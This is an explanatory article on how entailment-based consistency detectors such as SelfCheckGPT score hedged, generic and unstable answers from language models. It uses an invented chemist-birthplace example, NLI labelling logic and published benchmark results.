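# How entailment-based consistency detectors score hedged and generic answers from language models

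## Consistency detectors, and four sets of answers to test them on

A consistency detector flags likely errors in the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It runs the same question through the model several times, compares the answers, and treats disagreement as a sign that the answers are unreliable. It doesn't need a reference source to check the answers against, and many versions don't need access to the model's inner workings, so they also work on commercial systems that return only text.

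The reasoning behind it starts from how a language model produces text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one of them. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text mentions Messi often will put most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions. Twenty continuations of the Messi sentence will therefore mostly agree, while twenty of the John Smith sentence will vary widely. Loosely speaking, a model's answers vary more when it has learned less about the subject.

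A setting called temperature also affects how much the draws vary. At temperature T, the probability of drawing a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's raw score for that token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so ten runs give practically the same answer whether or not the model has any basis for it. At 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities. A detector therefore has to sample well above zero for agreement between the answers to be informative. Manakul and colleagues generate the answer they want to check at temperature 0 and compare it with twenty more generated at temperature 1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers at temperature 1, plus one at 0.1 that they treat as the model's best answer when grading its accuracy.

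Consistency detectors are meant to catch what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (incorrect) on the next, with nothing changed but the random seed. Comparing samples cannot expose falsehoods that the model has absorbed from its training text, because they come back in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these "self-consistent errors".

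So agreement is evidence of correctness, but the strength of that evidence varies. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. When they asked models the same question 100 times at temperature 1, a model's most frequent answer was more likely to be right the more often it came up. This held for every model they tested. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a weaker link on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Across 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, the rank correlation between a model's agreement with itself and the correctness of its majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

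Most detectors share a template, which Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) divide into an operator and an aggregator in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. The operator compares two answers to the same question, and the aggregator turns all the comparisons into one number. Ten answers make 45 pairs, or 90 if the order within a pair matters. Some detectors assign this number to the question as a whole, and others assign it to one answer, which they compare with the rest. Hedged and generic answers cause problems as early as the operator, which in many detectors is a natural language inference classifier.

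### Entailment, neutral and contradiction

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling an ordered pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment, neutral or contradiction. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how human labels vary, gave its annotators plain definitions: the label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if the premise does not provide enough information to tell.

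*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) defines entailment more precisely, in terms of possible worlds: a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. For example, "the chemist was born in Lyon" entails "the chemist was born in Europe", because the second statement is true in every world where the first is. The reverse fails because in some worlds the chemist was born elsewhere in Europe, such as Turin, so the label is neutral when "Europe" is the premise and "Lyon" is the hypothesis. Contradiction holds in both directions or in neither. "Lyon" and "Turin" contradict each other whichever is the premise, because there is no world where the same person was born in both.

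A one-word answer such as "Lyon" is neither true nor false on its own, so Farquhar and colleagues judge entailment in the context of the question. When they use their NLI classifier, they first join the question to each of the two answers. After "Where was the chemist born?", "Lyon" means that the chemist was born in Lyon.

Neutral is the label for pairs that are neither entailment nor contradiction. *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes it as a class defined by absence, with the example that "a person is outdoors" is compatible with "a person is at a park" but does not entail it. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, sort the concepts in a hypothesis by four possible relations to the premise: equivalence or generality, opposition, specificity, and no relation. NLI has no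 separate label for specificity, so a step from "Europe" to "Lyon" is labeled neutral, as is a step from "Lyon" to "the chemist played the violin", even though "Europe" and "Lyon" concern the same fact and the violin does not.

The usual classifiers learned these labels from MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 sentence pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Crowdworkers read a line from an existing text and wrote three sentences about the same situation, one "definitely correct", one that "might be correct" and one "definitely incorrect". The second supplied the neutral pair. For the test and development portions, four more people then labelled each pair, and the boundaries between the labels proved somewhat unclear even to human annotators. All five labels, including the writer's, matched on 58.2%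 of the pairs, and an individual label matched the final majority label 88.7% of the time.

### Hedged answers, generic answers and refusals

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) distinguishes three ways a reply can stop short of a flat, specific claim. A hedged answer is specific but marked as uncertain, such as "it was possibly Lyon". A generic answer expresses no doubt but is too coarse to settle the question, such as "somewhere in Europe". A refusal gives no answer, such as "that information is not available".

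Their own example is Einstein's date of birth. Suppose the sampled dates all fall in 1879 but differ in day and month. Refusing to answer would omit the year. "Probably March 10, 1879" includes the year, but the reader can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. "In 1879" gives exactly what the samples have in common.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) rates hedges on a scale from 0 to 1 called decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give to a claim, judging by the response alone. "I'm almost sure" scores much higher than "I have no idea, but", though both are hedges. Decisiveness does not depend on how specific the claim is, so "The chemist was born in Europe" is as decisive as "The chemist was born in Lyon".

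Papers differ in how they label hedged and generic answers, which matters when comparing them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, uses "hedging rate" for the share of questions a model did not attempt, though a model can hedge and still attempt a question. A grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's parameters, puts refusals and answers too vague to make a factual claim in a single class.

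### Measuring whether a detector works

To test a detector, researchers run it on many questions with known answers and check whether it gives wrong answers higher suspicion scores than right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so it depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. For example, if a detector gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the detector tends to rank right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

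Computing AUROC requires marking each included answer right or wrong. Hedged answers are fairly easy to mark. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, an answer that contradicts the reference is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". Generic answers are harder. Under the same rules, a reply that neither contradicts the reference nor gives it in full is "not attempted", so "somewhere in Europe" gets the same grade as a refusal. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall, reserve "partially correct" for nearly complete answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference is 24.8. Ellinger and Groh count a coarser answer as correct as long as it is true. Farquhar and colleagues have GPT-4 decide, yes or no, whether the answer means the same as the reference, so a generic answer must be marked either right or wrong.

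A detector that rates "somewhere in Europe" as reliable can therefore gain or lose AUROC on the same answer, depending on the grader. Individual graders are also inconsistent on such cases. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports running each of four graders twice on the same answers. "Cannot judge" and in-between verdicts such as "coarser" or "partial" were the least repeatable, while verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" were far more stable.

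### The chemist's birthplace

An invented example shows what a scoring formula does before any grader is involved. Someone asks a model "Where was the chemist born?" and samples ten answers. Here are four possible outcomes.

| Set | The ten answers | What a user would want a detector to report |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Lyon", ten times | Stable and informative |
| B | "Lyon" five times, "Turin" three times, "Ghent" twice | Unstable |
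| C | Ten wordings of "somewhere in Europe" | Stable and uninformative |
| D | The cities of set B in the same numbers, each hedged in varying words ("it may have been Lyon", "possibly Turin") | Unstable beneath its hedges |

The answers in set A could be stable and still be false, because the model could repeat a wrong town from its training text ten times. The detector can show only that the answer is stable. In set B, a majority vote would return "Lyon", but the user should also learn that half of the samples named somewhere else.

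Set C may contain no mistakes, and may even be the sensible reply for a model whose more specific answers look like set B. When Ellinger and Groh build training examples from sampled birthplaces, they pick the most specific value that at least 16 of 20 samples support, which is equivalent to eight of the ten answers in set B. No city or country in set B has that much support, since France has only the five answers that name Lyon, but all ten answers support the continent. The generic answer is then a fair summary of what the model can offer, though it doesn't give a town to someone who needs one. The answers in set C are less specific than those in set A but about equally consistent.

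Sets B and D differ only in wording. A person who reads "possibly Turin" is warned that the answer may be wrong, but doesn't learn that "Lyon" was the more common answer. A program that filters answers by the detector's score may ignore the hedge, so the score it uses has to reflect how much the cities vary across the answers.

### What to do with a neutral label

A detector treats two answers as agreeing if they entail each other and as disagreeing if they contradict each other. The neutral label shows neither agreement nor disagreement, so the designer has to choose how to treat it, and published detectors differ. Manakul and colleagues discard the label in the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT. Farquhar and colleagues measure semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning, and they use a strict grouping rule in one setting and a relaxed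 one in another. Yona and colleagues define confidence as one minus the share of sampled answers that contradict the answer being scored. The table applies each choice to the pair "Lyon" and "France", which is entailment in one direction and neutral in the other.

| Treatment of neutral | Rule | "Lyon" and "France" | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Only the classifier's values for entailment and contradiction enter the score | In the neutral direction, depends on which of those two values is larger | Manakul and colleagues |
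| Count it as a difference in meaning | Strict clustering: two answers share a group only if each entails the other | Two meanings | Farquhar and colleagues, single-sentence answers |
| Merge on one-way entailment | Relaxed clustering, or "non-defeating": two answers share a group if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other | One meaning | Farquhar and colleagues, biographies |
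| Count it as agreement | Only contradictions lower the confidence | No disagreement | Yona and colleagues |

Relaxed clustering allows a neutral label in one direction but not both. "In France" and "in a small town" are neutral in both directions, since neither entails the other. Both clustering rules therefore put them in separate clusters, while contradiction-rate confidence still counts them as agreeing.

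## How entailment classifiers label pairs of hedged or generic sentences

A detector's treatment of the neutral label matters more when the label is common, and hedged answers should produce it often. For example, a biographer who has narrowed a birthplace down to two cities could sincerely say both "it may have been Lyon" and "it may have been Turin". Both sentences can be true and neither entails the other, so neutral is the correct label in both directions.

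### The logic of hedges and coarse answers

Hedges differ in strength. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016), a paper on graded inference labels, uses a scale from the linguist Laurence Horn that runs from "certain" through "likely" to "possible". A claim with a stronger hedge entails the same claim with a weaker one, so "probably Lyon" entails "possibly Lyon", but not the reverse, because something possible can be unlikely.

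Two "probably" answers that name different cities are harder to reconcile. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) treats "probably A" as true when A has a probability of at least 0.5. Under that definition, "probably Lyon" and "probably Turin" can both be true only if each city has a probability of exactly 0.5. If "probably" means more than half, the two answers contradict each other, because their probabilities would add up to more than 1. If speakers use "probably" more loosely, for anything with a good chance, both can be true and the label is neutral again.

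When only one of the two answers is hedged, the label depends on whose knowledge the hedge describes. If both sentences draw on the same information, as two answers from the same model arguably do, nobody can accept both "it was Lyon" and "it may have been Turin", so the pair is a contradiction. But if "may" reports only what the second speaker knows, the chemist could have been born in Lyon while that speaker is still unsure, so the pair is neutral. According to *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024), logicians still argue about the correct logic of modals (words such as "may" and "must"), though they agree almost universally on many individual patterns.

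The table assumes one shared body of information and takes "probably" to mean more than half.

| First answer | Second answer | First as premise | Second as premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may have been Lyon | It may have been Turin | Neutral | Neutral |
| Probably Lyon | Possibly Lyon | Entailment | Neutral |
| Probably Lyon | Probably Turin | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Probably Lyon | Possibly Turin | Neutral | Neutral |
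| Unlikely to have been Lyon | Unlikely to have been Turin | Neutral | Neutral |
| Lyon | Possibly Lyon | Entailment | Neutral |
| Lyon | Possibly Turin | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Lyon | Somewhere in Europe | Entailment | Neutral |
| Possibly Lyon | Somewhere in Europe | Neutral | Neutral |
| Probably Lyon | Probably somewhere in Europe | Entailment | Neutral |
| Somewhere in Europe | A place in Europe | Entailment | Entailment |

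These rules give a correct label for every pair in the four sets of answers about the chemist. Of the 45 pairs in set B, 14 name the same city and 31 name different cities, so a perfect classifier would label 31 pairs as contradictions. The answers in set D name the same cities but hedge. If every hedge means "possibly", those 31 pairs become neutral. Counted in both directions, they give 62 neutral labels out of 90, and the other 28 are entailment. Hedges of unequal strength add a few more neutral labels. If two of the five Lyon answers said "probably" and the other three said "possibly", the neutral count would rise to 68.

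Set C has no neutral labels because its ten wordings of "somewhere in Europe" entail each other in both directions, just as ten repetitions of "Lyon" do. Generic answers get neutral labels only when they differ in how specific they are or describe different aspects of the place.

### What MultiNLI teaches a classifier

A trained classifier learns from examples rather than applying these rules. For most detectors, the examples come from MultiNLI, where the three labels are about equally common. Williams and colleagues had only the test and development portions checked, so the label on each of the 392,702 training pairs is the one the writer intended.

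Workers who had to write a sentence that "might be correct" could write an unhedged statement that the premise neither confirmed nor ruled out. For a premise about children tending their gardens, one worker wrote that all of the children love working in their gardens. "Might" describes the relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis itself needn't contain a hedge.

Modal verbs aren't associated with the neutral label in MultiNLI either. Williams and colleagues found them in 28% of the development pairs, compared with under 1% in SNLI, an earlier corpus built on image captions. Among the pairs with a modal, the most frequent label was entailment, at 35%, which is also its share in the whole corpus. A classifier therefore can't learn from MultiNLI that a modal verb by itself signals neutral. It could learn to associate negation with contradiction, since 48% of the pairs with a negation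 had that label. The modal count is a rough measure of hedging, though, because it includes verbs such as "will" and "can", leaves out adverbs such as "possibly", and doesn't distinguish pairs with one hedged sentence from pairs with two.

Even plainly worded pairs can be ambiguous. Williams and colleagues discuss "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other if they concern the same boat and are neutral otherwise. Putting the question before both answers, as Farquhar and colleagues do, should resolve this ambiguity in the chemist example.

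### Tests on "probably", "might" and "must"

Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, tested whether an NLI classifier takes account of hedging words. They started from sentence pairs for which people had estimated how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise. They took the numerical value of each hedging word from a survey of 123 people. For each pair, they wrote one version of the hypothesis with a word that fit the estimate and one with a word at least 40 percentage points off. After "A man in a white shirt taking a picture", for example, the fitting version is "It is certain that a man takes a picture" and the other might begin "It is unlikely that". The classifier passed an item if it gave the fitting version the higher probability of entailment.

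RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, passed 54.6% of these items after training on MultiNLI. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 89.5%. On synthetic items that combine several hedged facts with "and" and "or", it scored 49.2% with one round of combination and 41.7% with two, while people scored 97% and 93.5%. Training on examples of the task raised its accuracy to 84.4% on the first test and above 90% on both synthetic tests. The model could evidently learn what the hedging words mean, but it had learned very little of that from MultiNLI, where "probably" occurs only 814 times.

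A classifier whose scores barely change with hedging words would label "possibly Lyon" and "possibly Turin" a contradiction, much as it would "Lyon" and "Turin". This is an inference from the result, since Sileo and Moens compared entailment scores and did not count labels. They also used the small version of RoBERTa, with 123 million parameters, while detectors commonly use a larger model, DeBERTa-large.

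RoBERTa does better on the related task of telling the "must" of deduction ("it must be raining") from the "must" of obligation. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) found that it recognised the deductive sense 86% of the time, and 96% when it also saw the preceding sentence. But recognising that a word expresses a degree of belief is easier than working out what follows from it.

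Newer and much larger models handle the inferences better, though unevenly. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 language models yes/no questions, such as whether a man who will probably be at a party might be there. The models answered directly, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or turned down where the settings allowed it. The table shows the average accuracy across all 29 models on the inference patterns closest to pairs of hedged answers.

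| Inference | Valid? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From "probably" to "might" | Yes | 74.3% |
| From "must" to "probably" | Yes | 63.3% |
| From "probably" to "certain" | No | 68.3% |
| From "might" to "probably" | No | 44.7% |

Many models tended to answer either "yes" or "no" whatever the question. To expose this, Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5.

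These figures include negated questions such as "Does it not follow that...?", on which even strong models often failed. An NLI comparison is closer to the plain, affirmative questions. On those questions, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, accepted 97.7% of the valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 89.2% and rejected 87.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of the valid inferences but rejected only 64.8% of the invalid ones, so it often accepted that a stronger claim followed from a weaker one. None of the patterns compares two rival answers, such as "possibly Lyon" and "possibly Turin". How well these models would label the 31 mixed pairs in set D is unknown.

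### Degrees of likelihood within neutral

Pairs correctly labelled neutral can differ widely in how likely the hypothesis is. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, had crowdworkers use a slider to estimate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, in 61,597 pairs from SNLI. One premise was "A man is singing into a microphone." All five of its hypotheses were labelled neutral, but the estimates ranged from 95% for "A man performs a song" to 0.6% for a man singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. On average, crowdworkers gave training pairs labelled entailment 93%, neutral pairs 43% and contradictions 2%.

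Generic answers have the same problem. "Somewhere in Europe" is neutral towards both "France" and "Lyon", though it makes France much more likely than Lyon. A detector that uses only the label can't distinguish these cases.

Models can learn the finer scale if their training data contain it. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, to predict the estimates. Its predictions correlated at 0.64 with the human averages on the development pairs, or at 0.68 when it had first trained on ordinary SNLI labels. The same annotators, scoring pairs new to them, reached 0.70. A model trained only on the three labels, each converted to its average estimate, reached 0.52, and its predictions clustered around those three values.

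Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, used larger models for the same task. They found that language models asked directly for a probability give coarse answers and favour a few common numbers. Their model divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, assigns a probability to each, and returns the weighted average. They trained it on human estimates, on estimates that several language models produced and another judged, and on pairs where only the order of likelihood was known. It outperformed both earlier trained models and direct prompting by a large margin. Such a score could separate "France" from "Lyon" given "Europe", but a low score alone doesn't show whether a hypothesis conflicts with the premise or merely adds an unlikely detail.

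### Generic wording as a cue for entailment

Training on MultiNLI may also bias a classifier towards entailment when the hypothesis is vague. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because the crowdworkers' wording contained clues to the label. To write a hypothesis that was certain to be true, they often made the premise more general, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". In MultiNLI, the words most strongly associated with entailment include "some", "something" and "various".

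For "Lyon" followed by "somewhere in Europe", this tendency leads to the right label. It could lead to the wrong one when the hypothesis is vague about something the premise doesn't mention, as when "in France" is followed by "in some small town". The correct label is then neutral, but the wording favours entailment. Gururangan and colleagues didn't test coarse place names, and they note that even the most predictive words are rare in the data, so the size of the effect on generic answers is unknown. The effect makes no difference to set C, because a flawless classifier would also label every pair there entailment.

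### Are most hedged pairs labelled neutral?

No published study appears to have counted how NLI classifiers label pairs of hedged answers, though they are often said to label most such pairs neutral. The nearest check on a classifier used in a detector is in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), for which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar labelled 300 generated answers by hand. Their DeBERTa classifier correctly identified whether two answers meant the same in 92.7% of cases on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. These figures test only whether the classifier detects entailment in both directions, so a neutral pair mislabelled as contradiction would still count as correctly "different".

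Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, come closest to testing how entailment classifiers label hedged sentences, because they trained models to hedge and then compared the hedged answers. They warn that NLI models can label a hedge such as "almost impossible" as a contradiction even when the underlying assertions agree, and they have their judge remove hedges first. Whether that label is a mistake depends on what the detector is meant to compare. "It is almost impossible that it was Lyon" does contradict "it was very likely Lyon" when the complete sentences are compared, but the label is wrong if the detector is meant to compare only the city each answer named.

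Such negative hedges can be frequent. In one of the models that Eikema and colleagues trained, 73% of the 932 answers had a hedge between "impossible" and "somewhat doubtful". The correct labels for such answers can be the reverse of what a detector needs. Two answers that name the same city with opposite degrees of confidence contradict each other, while "unlikely to have been Lyon" and "unlikely to have been Turin" are neutral.

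Neutral labels do seem to be common between long answers, but for another reason. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, a method for scoring long texts, observe that one sampled reply to "Tell me about Einstein" may cover his research and another his personal life, so a sentence from one has no bearing on much of the other. When neutral is the most probable label, their method calculates the gap between the classifier's probabilities for entailment and contradiction. If the gap exceeds 0.1, it splits the sentence into single facts and compares those. Otherwise, it skips the sentence as irrelevant. Counting skipped sentences as half uncertain gave worse results, as did giving neutral a fixed weight of one half. Neutral labels evidently have several causes, so a high share of them among sampled answers wouldn't show that hedging caused them.

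The claim is logically correct when the hedges are weak and the answers name different things, but it has not been tested on trained classifiers. The results of Sileo and Moens suggest that a classifier trained on MultiNLI may miss many of the neutral labels that logic requires. A simple test would be to run the classifier on the same answers with and without their hedges and count the labels that change.

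A better classifier could fix only the neutral labels that are mistaken. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a baseline experiment using strict clustering on short trivia answers, missed entailments split answers with the same meaning into separate clusters, which inflated the entropy. A better classifier would put those answers in the same cluster.

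The same improvement could make a detector worse at set D. If the hedges meant "possibly", a perfect classifier would label all 31 pairs of different cities neutral, and the contradictions that show set B to be unstable would disappear. A cruder classifier that overlooked the hedges would keep them. The neutral labels follow logically from that reading of the hedges, but nobody appears to have tested whether detectors lose accuracy on hedged answers in this way. To find the disagreement in set D, a detector has to compare the cities without the hedges.

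## SelfCheckGPT, which discards the neutral label

SelfCheckGPT compares each complete sentence of a main answer, hedges included, with twenty samples. Each sentence gets a score from 0 (the samples support it) to 1 (probably hallucinated), and the passage's score is the average over its sentences. The method needs only text. When Manakul and colleagues published it in 2023, other ways of checking a model's output needed either its token probabilities, which services such as ChatGPT might not provide, or an external database of facts.

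SelfCheckGPT scores only the main answer. A contradiction between two samples does not affect the result unless at least one of them also conflicts with the main answer, so the method can miss their disagreement when the main answer is vague.

The paper describes five ways to compare a sentence with a sample. One uses an NLI classifier, and the others use text similarity, question answering, word frequencies and a prompt to a language model.

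### A score from two of the three labels

In the NLI variant, the sample is the premise and the sentence from the main answer is the hypothesis. The classifier is DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on MultiNLI. It produces a raw score, or logit, for each of the three labels, and normally a formula turns all three logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Manakul and colleagues use only the logits for entailment (z_e) and contradiction (z_c):

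P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

SelfCheckGPT scores the sentence by averaging this value over the samples. The paper states that the formula "ignores the neutral class" and keeps the result between 0 and 1. A probability calculated from all three labels would also lie between 0 and 1, so that range doesn't explain why the method drops the neutral label.

Dropping it makes little difference when the classifier strongly favours entailment or contradiction. It matters when the classifier favours neutral, as in these two invented pairs:

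| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for entailment | −1 | −2 |
| Logit for neutral | 4 | 4 |
| Logit for contradiction | −2 | −1 |
| Probability of neutral | 99% | 99% |
| Probability of entailment | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Probability of contradiction | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT score | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The classifier assigns almost all of the probability to neutral for both pairs, yet one pair scores as fairly safe and the other as fairly suspect. This happens because the score depends only on the difference between the entailment and contradiction logits, even when both labels have very low probability.

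That difference may still contain some information. Chen and colleagues found that neutral pairs vary widely in how likely the hypothesis is, and a classifier might lean towards entailment for likely hypotheses and towards contradiction for unlikely ones. But standard training doesn't directly reward this, because the usual loss for a pair labelled neutral depends only on the probability of neutral, not on how the remainder is split between the other two labels.

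The classifier released with SelfCheckGPT on Hugging Face has no neutral output. The example on its page pairs the premise "Kyle Walker has a personal issue" with a headline reporting that he will remain captain of Manchester City. A personal issue neither establishes nor rules out that he keeps the captaincy, so the correct label is neutral. The classifier returns 0.708 for entailment and 0.292 for contradiction. A user can't tell from these two numbers whether the classifier was uncertain between entailment and contradiction or would have given both low scores if it had a neutral option.

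### What the formula does with sets C and D

Set C gets a score near 0, like ten repetitions of "Lyon", because its wordings all entail each other.

A generic main answer would pass even if the samples were specific and disagreed with each other. Suppose the main answer is "somewhere in Europe" and the samples are the ten answers of set B. Lyon, Turin and Ghent are all in Europe, so every sample entails the main answer and the score is again near 0. With a perfect classifier, replacing a sentence with a more general one can't reduce the number of samples that entail it or increase the number that contradict it. But if the main answer is "Lyon" and the samples say "somewhere in Europe", the pairs are neutral and the score depends on the two small logits.

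Suppose that every hedge in set D means "possibly" and that the main answer, "it may have been Lyon", is compared with all ten hedged answers. The five samples that name Lyon score near 0, and the other five are neutral. The average over all ten is 0.13 if the neutral samples all resemble pair 1 in the table, and 0.37 if they all resemble pair 2. The unhedged answers of set B would average about 0.5, because the five samples that name another city contradict "Lyon".

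More samples would not correct this. They would reduce the random variation in which cities come up, but SelfCheckGPT would still score each neutral pair using the labels the classifier rejected. If the hedges did not affect the classifier's output, however, the score would return to about 0.5.

### The other four variants

All four would generally score a generic sentence as reliable if every sample supports it, but for different reasons. They differ more on hedged answers.

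The BERTScore variant measures the similarity between texts using a language model's internal representations of their words. It finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one under test, averages these similarities across samples, and subtracts the average from 1. A generic sentence that recurs in every sample gets a score near 0, but a specific sentence whose only error is a single name or number may also score near 0. Elaraby, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *HALO*, asked a model when the French basketball league LNB Pro A was founded. The model gave five identically worded answers, each with a different year. The BERTScore variant scored them 0.0004, which indicates almost perfect agreement, while the NLI variant scored them 0.99. The BERTScore variant could also give low scores to answers that share a hedge and differ only in the city.

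The question-answering variant generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence. A second model answers each question from the main answer and from each sample, and mismatches raise the score. "The chemist was born in Europe" might lead to a question about the continent, which would get the same answer from every sample. "It may have been Lyon" might lead to a question about the city, and a sample with "possibly Turin" would produce a mismatch. This variant could detect the disagreement in set D despite the hedges, if the question is about the city and the second model picks the city named in the sample.

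It also gives less weight to samples that can't answer the question. With the paper's settings, the score for one question is 4^n / (4^m + 4^n), where m and n are the weighted numbers of matches and mismatches. If the main answer is "Lyon" and every sample says only "somewhere in Europe", m and n should both be close to 0 and the score close to 0.5. A small majority has a large effect, so four matches and six mismatches give a score of 0.94.

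The n-gram variant builds a statistical model of word sequences from the samples and the main answer. Its most successful version counts single words and scores a sentence by its rarest word. If "Europe" appears in every sample, it does little to make the sentence suspect. But an unusual paraphrase of "somewhere in Europe" could raise the score even though it means the same thing. Hedges can also raise the score. In "it was conceivably Lyon", the rarest word may be "conceivably", and the score would then reflect the hedge rather than the city.

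The prompt variant asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence, yes or no. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1, and anything else as 0.5. A sample that is neutral towards a sentence doesn't support it, so the correct answer is "no", which gives the highest possible score. The prompt variant thus counts neutral pairs as disagreement, while the NLI variant discards the neutral label. If the judge follows the question strictly, "possibly Turin" doesn't support "possibly Lyon", and the main answer in set D gets about 0.5, as in set B.

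Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 and ChatGPT judge whether the sample supported the sentence in the same 7,632 sentence-sample pairs, and the two models gave opposite answers for 18% of them. The paper doesn't break these disagreements down by type, so it isn't known whether vague or hedged sentences caused more of them.

### The WikiBio experiment

No standard dataset for detecting hallucinations existed at the time, so Manakul and colleagues made one. They took 238 subjects, mostly people, from the longest fifth of the articles in the test portion of WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies. GPT-3 wrote a passage about each from the prompt "This is a Wikipedia passage about", followed by the name. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences in the passages.

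| Label | Definition | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inaccurate | Entirely hallucinated and unrelated to the topic | 761 | 39.9% |
| Minor inaccurate | Related to the topic but partly non-factual | 631 | 33.1% |
| Accurate | The information is accurate | 516 | 27.0% |

Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences, and the worse label counted when they disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.595 for the three labels and 0.748 when the two kinds of inaccuracy were merged.

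The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged sentences that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of the target class that the detector flags. The AUC-PR of random guessing depends on how common the class is, which is not true of AUROC. About 73% of the sentences were inaccurate, so a random detector of inaccurate sentences scores about 73 out of 100. The table's last column gives the correlation between a method's passage scores and the human labels averaged over each passage.

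| Method | Detecting inaccurate sentences | Detecting accurate sentences | Correlation by passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 72.96 | 27.04 | |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.21 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single words | 85.63 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
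| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

The NLI variant came close to the prompt variant and took much less compute, but it did not beat the remaining methods on every task. On the harder task of finding major inaccuracies in passages that were not entirely hallucinated, it scored 45.17, compared with 45.96 for BERTScore and 53.19 for the prompt variant.

Neutral pairs should be common between biographies of this length, so the NLI variant's good results suggest that discarding the neutral label doesn't do much harm on such text. They don't show that discarding it helps, because the paper reports no version that keeps the label.

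The annotation labels did not distinguish generic true sentences from specific ones. If a person was born in Lyon, "He was born in Europe" would get the same accurate label as a sentence that named the city, and a detector would be rewarded for giving it a low score. The label definitions also have no rule for hedges, so an annotator would have to decide whether the hedge in "he may have been born in Turin" made the sentence accurate. Hedged sentences were probably rare in the data, since the prompt asked for encyclopedia prose, but the paper doesn't count them.

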